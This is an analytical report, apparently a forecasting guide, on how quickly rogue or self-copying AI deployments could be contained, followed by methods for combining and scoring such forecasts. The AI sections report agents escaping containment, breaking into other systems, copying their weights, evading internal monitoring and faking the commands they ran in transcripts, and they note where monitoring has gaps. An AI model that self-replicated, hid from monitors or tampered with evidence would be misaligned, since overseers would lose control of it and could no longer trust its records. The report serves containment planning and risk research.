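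## Estimating how fast a self-copying AI system could be shut down

An AI system that copied its weights to outside machines could start the copies itself, and each copy could make more, whereas stolen weights do nothing until the thief loads them onto a computer. But a running copy needs chips, power and usually a network connection, and responders can take these away without destroying every stored file. They can contain the incident even if stored files remain, as long as nothing ever restarts them. A forecast therefore has to cover how fast responders can stop the running copies and how likely it is that a person or a program will restart the stored ones.

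### What a copy needs to keep running

To persist, a self-copying AI system needs its weights, suitable hardware, a way to pay for the hardware, and enough concealment that nobody switches it off. The speeds below are judgements based partly on takedown times from the campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike.

| What the copy needs | Who can cut it off | Likely speed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
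| Weights | The developer, before they leave | Minutes to hours | Nobody can recall them afterwards |
| Rented chips | The cloud company | Hours to days after finding the account | The copy may look like any other customer |
| Hacked chips | The machine's owner | Days to weeks | The owner has to notice or believe a warning |
| Money | Payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Days | Chips already paid for keep running |
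| Concealment | Investigators | No typical time | Depends on the system's skill |

Cutting off money works much faster against a large model than a small one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models that each run on a single data-centre chip, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent. Even if it earned nothing, one copy could run for three and a half to seven months on $5,000. The same sum would run a model the size of Kimi K3 for about three days, at the $1,700 a day estimated earlier.

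Whether responders can cut off the hardware depends on where it is. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technical hurdles to tracking chip shipments or restricting what data centres run. They give their lowest readiness rating to controls built into chips and to restrictions on personal computers.

Controls built into chips could help most with a hidden cluster, which responders currently have to find before they can switch it off. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid authorisation, which a regulator could stop renewing. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need to be made harder to bypass, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate on its use.

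### Copies inside the developer's own computers

A rogue deployment inside an AI company runs on hardware that the company owns or rents, so responders can stop it without anyone else's permission. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was the first systematic study of whether AI agents could start one. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a summary by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, METR worked with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that agents at all four could start small rogue deployments.

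David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a hostile Claude could escape notice. Rein found gaps that would let an agent run roughly one copy of a leading model without anyone watching. Anthropic's monitoring was unlikely to catch any single rogue act, but an agent would need many such acts to achieve anything significant. Rein estimated that the company would catch the agent within a few days, or at most weeks.

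That estimate measures dwell time, because it ends when someone notices the deployment. METR's findings on what would happen after detection are also fairly reassuring. To survive an investigation, an agent would have to keep its transcripts, cloud records and logins consistent with one another, and the agents METR studied made obvious mistakes when they tried to hide. Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance when METR asked them to distinguish 16 effective strategies for evading the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones. Rein expected responders to find and undo most of what a rogue deployment had done.

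Two months later, OpenAI's agents showed how much the speed of containment depends on the response. The agents hid very little, but OpenAI took about 55 days from the first sighting to contain them, because staff saw the early signs and let the agents keep running. The agents also learned to tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, an agent made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. These were small and fairly obvious trials, aimed at an automated scorer, but a human investigator would read the same transcripts. The researchers saw no successful attempt to rewrite logs after the event, although their data stopped on 13 July.

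Getting weights out of the company is harder than starting an internal copy. At the time of METR's report, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights, and Google DeepMind was still planning such a rule. According to 80,000 Hours, Meta had no known equivalent.

### What the replication tests found

Early tests measured the skills for self-replication one at a time. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2025, covered obtaining resources, copying weights out, setting up a model on new hardware, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. The institute never asked a model to perform all the steps in sequence. Across its evaluations, the success rate on self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but it saw no model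 try to replicate spontaneously.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published the first test of the whole self-copying sequence, including a break-in. Air and colleagues told each model to break into a second computer and set up a working AI model there, along with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run counted as successful only if the new copy answered requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments.

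| Model | Released | Working copy set up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 runs (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | – | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did more than half the time. Excluding refusals is right for estimating what a system could do if it tried to copy itself. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own, so their results show that they could install a model on a hacked machine, but not that they could get their own weights out of Anthropic or OpenAI.

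Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 was in copying the weights. Opus 4 broke into the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.6 did both in 35 of 36.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third in India. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then ended the experiment. In tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, so a chain like this would often break.

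The targets were easy to attack. Each had one simple flaw, no defensive software, and a useful password stored where the model could find it. The researchers also told the model which machine to attack and made sure the machine had a suitable chip. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with such chips is probably the main obstacle to self-replication on the real internet.

Landymore reports conflicting views of the implications in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said the world was fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. O'Reilly is probably right about a well-monitored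 company, but large transfers are routine at businesses that work with AI, which are also the ones with the chips a copy needs.

### The dispute over hidden copies

METR argued in 2024 that capable AI agents could run on many small, hidden clusters of chips, and that it would be impractical for authorities to find and shut down all of them. A month earlier, the security researcher Rohlf had called autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term (*AI Replication*, 2024).

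Rohlf argued that a copy needs particular chips, storage and a steady income. Rohlf accepted that legitimate online work could probably pay for running a model, though not for training a new one, and that ransomware could bring in far more. But Rohlf argued that no model at the time could plan and earn such an income by itself or break into other systems in real time, and that an agent usually couldn't study a distant system closely enough to find a way in. Rohlf also pointed out that worms had become rarer as companies patched faster and got better at detecting them.

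Evidence from 2026 has made the part of this argument about hacking out of date. Models in Palisade's tests found and used flaws without help, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had real defences. Rohlf had expected the more immediate danger to be an agent breaking out of its own test environment, because it could study that environment directly, and the July incident began that way.

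The economic part has held up better. 80,000 Hours reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. In four runs, it made nothing. The scarcity of suitable machines also still matters, as Air and colleagues acknowledge.

METR's argument is about agents that are good at hiding, and its own May report found that current agents were not. The argument is therefore compatible with Rohlf's, which is about agents that hide badly and earn little. Rohlf and METR disagree about how soon more capable agents will arrive.

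Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead both METR's report and the investigation of the July incident, wrote in August 2026 that leading agents would probably be able to establish a covert, lasting deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about February 2027. Cotra worries that such a deployment could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models while the company unknowingly supplied its computing power.

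This route avoids most of the obstacles Rohlf describes, since the copies would already be on suitable chips that someone else was paying for. It also affects the estimate for internal copies, because responders who can't trust their monitoring may have to shut down far more than the copies they know about. The July agents are good evidence that large groups of agents can cooperate on a forbidden goal for days, but weaker evidence that they can hide from people, because most of the July agents weren't trying to hide.

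### When new copies outpace removal

If copies spread outside the developer's computers, responders have to remove them faster than they multiply. Suppose that each running copy makes b new working copies a day, and that responders shut each one down after an average of L days. Each copy then makes R = b × L others in its lifetime, and a population that starts at N₀ changes as

N(t) = N₀ × exp((b − 1/L) × t).

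The population shrinks if R is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

Palisade's 54 minutes per copy is a poor guide to b. A population that doubled every 54 minutes would go from one copy to more than 100 million in a day, and would run out of machines long before that. b depends more on how long it takes to find another suitable machine. The next table uses an invented rate of one new copy every ten days and starts with 1,000 copies.

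| Average time before shutdown | New copies per copy (R) | Time until 100 are left | Time until one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.2 | 6 days | 17 days |
| 5 days | 0.5 | 23 days | 69 days |
| 9 days | 0.9 | 7 months | 20 months |
| 20 days | 2 | Never | Never |

In the bottom row, defenders find copies about as fast as companies usually find intruders, and the population doubles every two weeks. Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days implies an average of about 20 days if defenders have the same chance of finding an intruder every day. If the invented copying rate were right, responders would need to find copies about twice as fast as that just to stop the growth.

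Small improvements matter most near the threshold. Reducing the average time from nine days to five cuts the time until one copy is left from 20 months to about ten weeks. A warning telling cloud companies what to look for could achieve this, unless the copies change their behaviour in response.

### "Extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery

Gruetzemacher divides loss of control into cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. Containment and clean-up plans are useful only in the first kind. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends making changes beforehand so that regaining control becomes possible, even if costly, for instance by keeping power supplies fitted with physical off switches that no cyberattack can bypass.

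In a forecast, "impossible" is the share of outcomes in which the system is never contained. That share depends on preparation as well as on the AI system. A country that can quickly identify every large group of chips might be able to contain an escaped system that a country without that ability could not.

Measures that would do serious damage themselves are harder to authorize. Gruetzemacher argues that governments should take a measure only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would do. Shutting down power over a wide area could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people, so leaders would first need time to become very sure of the threat. In the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, the players learned that rogue AI agents were behind the cyberattack about one week of game time after it began. The designers chose that delay rather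 than measuring it, but a system that copies itself in under an hour could spread widely in that time.

Lifting such measures too early can let the system recover. A network shutdown stops copies from coordinating but leaves them on their machines, and they may start again when the connection returns. Gruetzemacher also describes a system that hides parts of itself on consumer devices and leaves behind a program that checks for signs that the emergency is over. The restarted system could also use what it had learned from its first attempt. Responders would then have to begin containment again, after the shutdown had already caused its full disruption.

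Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to eliminate the threat first and then restart systems in a limited "safe mode". Replacing the affected equipment would give more certainty, but few governments would accept the cost.

Lifting restrictions can restart an incident, so a forecast question should start its waiting period when the restrictions end. Otherwise, a country that had turned off its internet for two weeks could report the incident contained the day before it turned the internet back on.

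### Last resorts

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures for the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. Vermeer chose measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but considers them the better choice when responders know where the system is.

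One measure is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. Some would multiply and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find and delete its copies. Neither kind exists yet, and Vermeer warns that they might also get out of control. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be better suited to the clean-up than to the initial containment, because they can't immediately cut a system off from its infrastructure.

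Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based there. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could store the addresses it needed. Disrupting the way networks route traffic would require control of many companies outside the United States. Physically disconnecting everything is infeasible because the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, in use or planned, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but it would not delete any copies of the AI, and responders would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

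The most extreme measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then the effect is uncertain, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold and data centres may be well shielded. The pulse could also wreck the power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

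Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable against a system that has already spread worldwide. They therefore add little to the chance of containing such a system. The internet measures might temporarily slow its growth, but that would help only if responders could use the time to find the copies.

### Ranges for three cases

The estimates below are judgements. They count time from detection and assume AI systems about as capable as the best of late 2026. For internal copies, containment requires 14 days with no sign of the copies after normal work resumes. For external copies, it requires 120 such days, because disabled malware has often returned after several months.

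| Case | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Never contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies only on the developer's computers | 4 hours | 1.6 days | 6 weeks | 3% |
| A few copies outside | 2 days | 19 days | Never | 25% |
| Hundreds of copies or more, in many countries | 4 months | Never | Never | 60% |

The internal estimate adapts the earlier one for a developer stopping its own model. It uses the higher 40% chance of a slow response because the system may be hiding. It also doubles the median time for quick responses to 12 hours, because responders have to search for copies they don't know about. The 3% allows for a deployment that has compromised the company's monitoring or that escapes during the response. If Cotra is right about the next few months, both the 90th percentile and the 3% are too low.

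For external copies, the chance of containment within t days is F(t) = (1 − p) × G(t), where p is the chance that responders never contain them and G is the lognormal distribution of containment times when they do. With a few copies, p is 25%, and G has a median of 10 days and a σ of 1.5. The median is slightly longer than a typical Cobalt Strike takedown takes in the United States, because responders have to find several machines and stop them at nearly the same time. This gives an estimated 30% chance of containment within a week and 58% within 30 days. The estimate assumes that no person is helping the system. If someone has kept the weights and wants to run them again, the estimates for stolen weights apply.

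For a dispersed population, p is 60% and G has a median of nine months and a σ of 1.2, which gives a 24% chance of containment within a year. The estimate is pessimistic partly because agents as clumsy as those METR studied in the spring would probably never spread this far, so a system that had done so would be better at hiding, earning money or breaking in. Responders would also need cooperation from many countries. The US clean-up of PlugX finished 16 months after researchers took over its control server, even though that malware had a built-in command to delete itself.

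A dispersed population could also become much less dangerous long before responders contain it. Cloud companies might quickly remove the copies on large rented clusters, leaving smaller models on scattered machines. In the growth model above, responders who shut copies down after an average of five days remove 90% of them in 23 days but need another 46 days to get down to one copy. As with malware, a separate forecast for removing 90% of the running copies is useful, because that may take weeks or months even if full containment never happens.

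## Combining the estimates into a forecast and scoring it

The same procedure works for all four cases. The forecaster defines the question, chooses and weights base rates, splits the response into stages, estimates each stage, combines the estimates, adjusts for how well prepared the organisation is, and checks the result against known cases. Defining the question has to come first, because a base rate is only useful if it measures the time between the same two events as the forecast.

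### Weighting the base rates

More than one record may be relevant to an incident. Suppose a developer runs most copies of its model, but some customers run copies on their own servers. Going by the record of developers halting their own models, there is a 66% chance of containment within a day. The breach model with a 20-day median gives about 2%. The weight on each record is the forecaster's probability that this incident will turn out like the ones in it. With weights of 80% and 20%, the chance of containment within a day is

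0.8 × 66% + 0.2 × 2% ≈ 53%.

Forecasters should average the probabilities in this way rather than the medians. The two medians are 10 hours and 20 days, and their weighted average is more than four days, even though the combined forecast gives a better than even chance of containment within one day.

### Splitting the response into stages

Base rates describe whole responses, so they don't show which part of a particular response is likely to be slow. Nuclear engineers have long faced this problem when estimating whether operators can act before a reactor is damaged. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides an operator's task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. Time to containment is measured from detection, so an AI forecast needs only the other four.

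Suh, Kim and Park (2021), in *Time uncertainty analysis method for level 2 human reliability analysis*, applied a similar split to an accident in which a reactor loses its cooling water. They estimated separate times for diagnosing the problem and choosing a strategy, carrying it out, checking that it worked, and bringing in portable pumps. Some of their data came from tabletop exercises, and they assumed emergency staff would need about two hours to reach the site and start work. AI developers could collect the same kind of data by timing each stage of a shutdown drill.

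Each stage needs at least a median and a bad case. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that lognormal distributions generally fit operators' response times best. In one set of experiments the 95th percentile was as much as six times the median, while a factor of two seems reasonable for long tasks. For the quick responses in the earlier developer estimate, the factor is about seven. This is slightly above the highest of these results, which seems right for staff who have had much less practice than a reactor crew.

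### Why medians don't add

The total time is the sum of the stage times, but the median total is usually not the sum of the stage medians. Suppose, with invented figures, that diagnosis, authorisation and cutting off access each take 1 hour with probability 60% and 10 hours with probability 40%. Each stage has a median of 1 hour, so the medians add up to 3 hours. But if the stages are independent, the chance that all three take 1 hour is only 0.6³, or 22%. There is a further 43% chance that exactly one stage takes 10 hours, which makes the total 12 hours, so that is the median.

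*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) shows the same effect in software patching, where it adds the time to develop a patch to the time to install it. Very short delays are the most likely in each stage, but a very short total is unlikely because both stages would have to be quick.

The stages of a real response are rarely independent, because one problem can slow several of them. If staff mistake an AI agent's attack for a harmless test, they will wake the wrong people, ask for the wrong permission and shut down the wrong machine. The next table compares independent stages with the extreme case in which one cause slows all three.

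| | Independent stages | One cause slows every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| Mean | 13.8 hours | 13.8 hours |
| 90th percentile | 21 hours | 30 hours |

In both columns, the mean total time is the sum of the individual means. The shared cause makes typical responses faster and bad ones slower, so a forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will overestimate the median time and underestimate how long the bad cases take.

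A survey that CrowdStrike commissioned in 2019 suggests that real delays are strongly correlated. According to Barracuda's *Cybersecurity teams are losing the race against time* (2019), 11% of respondents said their organisation could detect an intruder within a minute, 9% that it could investigate within 10 minutes, and 33% that it could contain an incident within an hour. 5% claimed all three, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if these abilities were independent. Some of the correlation may come from respondents who were optimistic about everything, but organisations that are good at one stage are probably also good at the others.

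Correlation can also arise within a single response. Chang lists conditions that make a failure at one task more likely to affect the next: the same people do both, close together in time, in the same place, using the same procedure or equipment. Nearly all of these conditions hold when an on-call engineer handles a whole incident alone at night, working from one set of logs.

The simplest way to handle this is to estimate the chance of a misdiagnosis and give every stage two sets of times, one for a correct diagnosis and one for a wrong one. A computer can draw a time for each stage, add up the times and repeat this 10,000 times. The middle total is the median. The developer estimate's split between quick and slow responses is a shortcut to the same result. Repair records from other fields show a similar split. In *Probabilistic Repair Logistics Modeling for Utility-Scale PV Inverter Fleets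 Using Event-Driven Simulation* (2026), most repairs to solar-power equipment took a predictable time, but some took far longer because of missing parts, transport problems or repeated diagnosis.

### Allowing for failure

Adding stages always produces a finite total, so it leaves out incidents that responders never contain. A formula from medical statistics corrects this. If p is the chance that they never contain the incident, the chance that it is still uncontained at time t is

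S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₁(t),

where S₁(t) is the chance that an incident they do eventually contain is still open at time t. S₁ starts at 100% and falls to zero, so S starts at 100% and falls to p. This is the earlier F(t) seen from the other side, since S(t) = 1 − F(t).

*Laplacian-P-splines for Bayesian inference in the mixture cure model* (2021) traces the formula to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. Doctors use it for diseases in which some patients are cured and never relapse.

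As with stolen weights, the forecast has no finite median when p is more than one half, because S(t) never falls to 50%. When p is smaller, the median is still later than it would be without failures. With a 25% chance of failure, for example, the median is the time by which two-thirds of the containable incidents have ended.

It is hard to estimate p from past cases because a slow case looks the same as a hopeless one until it ends. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a leukaemia trial. Over seven years, the share of patients without a relapse or other failure levels off, which suggests that some are cured. In the first year of the same data, the share is still falling and it is unclear where it will settle. The tutorial also cites a comparison of six cancer trials in which early estimates from cure models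 differed from later ones in no predictable direction.

The AI incidents of 2026 are less than a year old, so p has to come mainly from asking how containment could fail, for example because a government holds the file. A forecast of "never" can't be checked without a deadline. *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects on Event Probability* (2026) defines a cure relative to a fixed horizon, and a forecaster could likewise define "never" as "not within ten years".

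### Four illustrative forecasts

These forecasts apply the formula to four invented incidents, using the judgements from the earlier sections. All times run from detection.

| Incident | Never contained (p) | Within 1 day | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 1 year | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own model misbehaves | 1% | 65% | 81% | 92% | 99% | The developer can switch it off, but one response in four is slow |
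| An AI-assisted attack breaches five organisations | 5% | Under 1% | 15% | 53% | 91% | The slowest victim sets the pace |
| A criminal or employee steals model weights | 60% | 22% | 30% | 30% | 35% | Responders rarely recover a copy that gets out |
| A few self-made copies run outside the developer's computers | 25% | 5% | 30% | 58% | 74% | Responders have to find every machine |

For the developer's own model, the increase between a week and a month comes almost entirely from cases where staff first dismissed the problem or a repair failed. The 1% added to the earlier estimate allows for a model that escapes while staff are still deciding what to do.

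The cyberattack forecast assumes the provider takes three days to identify and warn the victims, which is why containment within a day is so unlikely. The last of the five victims then takes a median of three weeks to contain the intrusion. The forecast allows a 5% chance that a victim never acts on the warning or never finds the intruder's last foothold. The probability of containment within one year is below 95% because some victims take many months.

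For stolen weights, the forecast assumes that responders who stop the transfer typically do so in about 12 hours, so the figure hardly changes between a week and a month. The increase to 35% comes from the few cases where police recover every copy, which the forecast assumes takes a median of a year.

The last forecast extends to one year the earlier forecast for a few outside copies. By then, nearly all the containment efforts that were going to succeed have done so, and p makes up most of the remaining 26%.

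The stolen weights and the outside copies have the same chance of containment within a week, but the copies are more than twice as likely to be contained within a year. A planner who considered only the first week would miss this difference.

### Adjusting and checking

The adjustment for preparedness should change the part of the forecast that preparation affects. If a developer has rehearsed its shutdown, lowering the chance of a slow response from 25% to 10% raises the chance of containment within a week from 81% to 92%. If a developer is badly prepared, raising the chance of a slow response to 40% lowers the chance of containment within a week to 70%. For stolen weights, a limit on how fast data can leave the network would raise the chance of stopping the transfer but would not help with recovery afterwards.

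Chang warns that analysts can count overlapping influences twice. In an AI forecast, this could happen if the base rate for containment time came from well-prepared companies and the forecaster then shortened the estimate because the company in question was well prepared.

The last step is to check where known cases fall in the forecast. OpenAI's 55 days is at about the 96th percentile of the developer forecast, and Grok's three to nine hours lies between the 21st and 47th. But those incidents helped set the figures, so the match proves little. A stricter test is to leave out one case, such as OpenAI's. A forecaster would then have seen developers take effective measures over GPT-4o, Grok and Anthropic's evaluations within about a day, and might have used the quick distribution alone. That distribution gives a delay of 55 days a chance of less than one in 100,000. An error that large means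 the forecast leaves out a way the response can fail, in this case staff seeing the warning signs and letting the agents keep running.

### Updating during an incident

Once an incident is under way, the forecaster has to drop the outcomes that have already failed to happen. The chance that responders contain it between now, t, and a later time, u, is

(S(t) − S(u)) ÷ S(t),

and the chance that they never will is p ÷ S(t). The next table applies both formulas to the developer forecast.

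| Time since detection | Chance of containment in the next 24 hours | Median further wait | Never contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 10 hours | 1% |
| 1 day | 20% | 8 days | 3% |
| 7 days | 5% | 16 days | 5% |
| 30 days | 3% | A month | 13% |

The longer an incident has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Most quick responses have ended by the close of the first day, so an incident that is still open then has about a 70% chance of being a slow one, up from 25% at the start. A manager who is told on the second day that containment will take "a few more hours" should ask what has changed since the first day and begin arranging relief shifts.

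Elapsed time is weaker evidence than the cause of the delay. If responders have just found the right diagnosis and only need to close known accounts, the forecaster should ignore the table and make a new estimate from the remaining stages. If a repair has just failed, the forecaster should be more pessimistic than the table, because an intruder or agent has got past a defence that responders trusted.

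### Scoring a forecast

Brier devised the usual score for probability forecasts in 1950 to judge weather forecasters, as *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) recounts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to "contained within seven days", and responders contain the incident on day ten. The score is

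(0.60 − 0)² = 0.36.

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.36, but that one score doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong, since events with a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time. Over many forecasts, however, forecasters get better average scores by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. If the true chance is 60%, a forecaster who says 60% averages 0.24, while one who exaggerates to 90% averages 0.33.

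At this deadline, containment on day ten scores the same as containment a year later. Averaging the forecast's scores at several deadlines, such as a day, a week, a month and a year, gives some credit for being close.

An incident that is still open at the deadline is easy to score as not contained. Scoring is harder when the record ends before the deadline. If a company stops publishing updates on day five, nobody outside it can tell whether it contained the incident by day seven. Leaving such cases out would favour forecasters who expect quick containment.

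Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, recommend cutting the forecast off where the record ends and scoring only what observers could have seen. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast for an incident last seen open on day five scores −ln S(5), where S(5) is the probability it gave to the incident still being open then. A forecaster who gave this a 50% chance would score 0.69, which is better than the 1.61 for one who gave it 20%. If observers see the incident contained, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to the time of containment.

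Some popular alternatives can reward forecasters for stating a forecast they don't believe. Jonkers and colleagues note that this can happen with one common score for unresolved cases and with standard ways of averaging the Brier score over time. In their experiments, scores that took their weights from the forecast sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the correct one. The safer methods have the same weakness as the Kaplan–Meier estimate when companies stop reporting on responses that are going badly. Ideally, the organisation should therefore agree in advance to report the incident's status on the deadline.

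### Too few cases

The 25% chance of a slow response comes from one slow case in four. A standard 95% confidence interval for one in four runs from under 1% to about 81%, so the data barely constrain the figure. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, RAND, 2022) notes that large cyber incidents have been rare and that their early stages are hard to distinguish from everyday incidents.

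Even a bigger sample can miss the cases that matter most. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) examined 60,767 security events at one organisation and found that the largest 100 took up 25% of the response effort. A random sample of 50 from all the events would have a 92% chance of including none of those 100.

Telling good forecasters from bad ones by their scores also takes a long time. Suppose the true chance is always 60%, one forecaster says 60% and another says 80%. The better forecaster would need about 65 independent incidents to have a 95% chance of being ahead on the Brier score. There won't be 65 well-documented AI incidents soon, so forecasters should practise on data breaches and service outages, which are common and usually end, so the forecasts can be scored.

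### Relying on publicised incidents

*California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its experimental agents had escaped containment more than 80 times. If that is right, the July attack on Hugging Face is one well-known case among many. If staff stopped all the others within hours, the share of slow responses would be closer to 1% than to 25%. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, so some of the other responses may have been slow too. Until more details come out, these allegations are a reason to widen the estimate in both directions.

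Disclosure rules also leave gaps. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. In the study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could have withdrawn silently before it approved the release of its private information. Independent studies may therefore over-represent companies that are content with the evaluators' findings.

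Recent records are also incomplete because some incidents are reported late. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) found that reporting delays fall into two groups, probably because some events come to light almost at once and others only after a long time. A list of 2026 incidents compiled in December 2026 will be missing some of those reported late, which probably also took the longest to contain.

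### Base rates from before AI-speed attacks

Most of the breach and malware records describe human attackers. Hugging Face said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that AI agents sharply increase how many routes an attacker can test, how quickly it replaces failed ones, and how much evidence defenders have to interpret. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls for safeguards that work at the speed of the agents and expects other companies' models to reach similar abilities soon.

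AI affects some stages of incident response more than others, so old durations should not all be multiplied by the same factor. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tested language models on attack logs. The slowest model needed less than two minutes to analyse each five-minute stretch of activity, but according to the paper, human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the response time.

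The stage model lets a forecaster change only the stages that AI affects. Suppose that in older cases diagnosis took 20 hours on average, approval 10 and cutting off access 20, for a total of 50 (invented figures). Now suppose that AI tools halve the diagnosis time, but an attack by AI agents leaves twice as many footholds to remove, which doubles the time needed to cut off access. The new average is 10 + 10 + 40 = 60 hours, which is 10 hours longer than before despite the faster diagnosis.

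## Working out what earlier warning is worth

Time to containment is counted from detection, so an earlier warning makes the whole response happen sooner but doesn't shorten that time. The value of an earlier warning depends on how the harm grows. Harm may build up steadily, double at regular intervals, or become irreversible at a certain point, and one incident can follow different patterns at different stages.

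### Steady harm

If an incident causes k units of harm an hour, detecting it D hours earlier prevents k × D units of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intruder copies 1,000 customer records an hour, goes unnoticed for ten days, and keeps access for two more days while responders work, taking 288,000 records in all. Detection three days earlier would have protected 72,000 of them, a quarter of the total. If the intruder had gone unnoticed for 100 days, detection three days earlier would still have protected 72,000 records, but only about 3% of the total. Cutting an hour from the response prevents as much harm as detecting the incident an hour earlier, so an organisation should pay for whichever is cheaper.

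IBM's studies of data breaches seem to show how much delay costs. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that breaches in the 2026 study that took more than 200 days to identify and contain cost an average of $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. The gap was similar in 2025, at $5.01 million against $3.87 million. SecureWorld attributes the 2026 difference "almost entirely" to speed and describes a "200-day cost cliff".

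Comparing the average cost of breaches shorter and longer than 200 days can't show whether costs jump at 200 days. If costs rose smoothly with time, the longer breaches would still cost more on average, and the same would be true of any other dividing line.

It is also unclear how much of the extra cost comes from delay. In IBM's 2025 data, breaches through a supplier took 267 days and cost $4.91 million, while those caused by a system error took 216 days and cost $3.61 million. A supplier breach may cost more because it affects more companies, however long it lasts. Breaches through stolen credentials and through software flaws took almost the same time (246 and 245 days), yet their average costs differed by $430,000.

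Cost and duration may also rise together because some breaches are larger or more confusing. These take longer to investigate, and IBM counts the investigation as part of the cost. Detection and escalation, the category that includes investigation, made up $1.47 million of the 2025 average, about a third. Organisations with strong security teams may also have shorter, cheaper breaches. IBM acknowledges that it left out variables that might explain its results and extrapolated costs instead of using actual cost data. The 2026 gap of $1.33 million therefore probably overstates what an organisation would save by bringing a long breach under 200 days.

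The gap suggests that the cost of an ordinary breach grows slowly. The longer breaches probably lasted several months more than the shorter ones, but they cost only 31% more. A cost that doubled every month would grow 32-fold in five months.

### Harm that doubles

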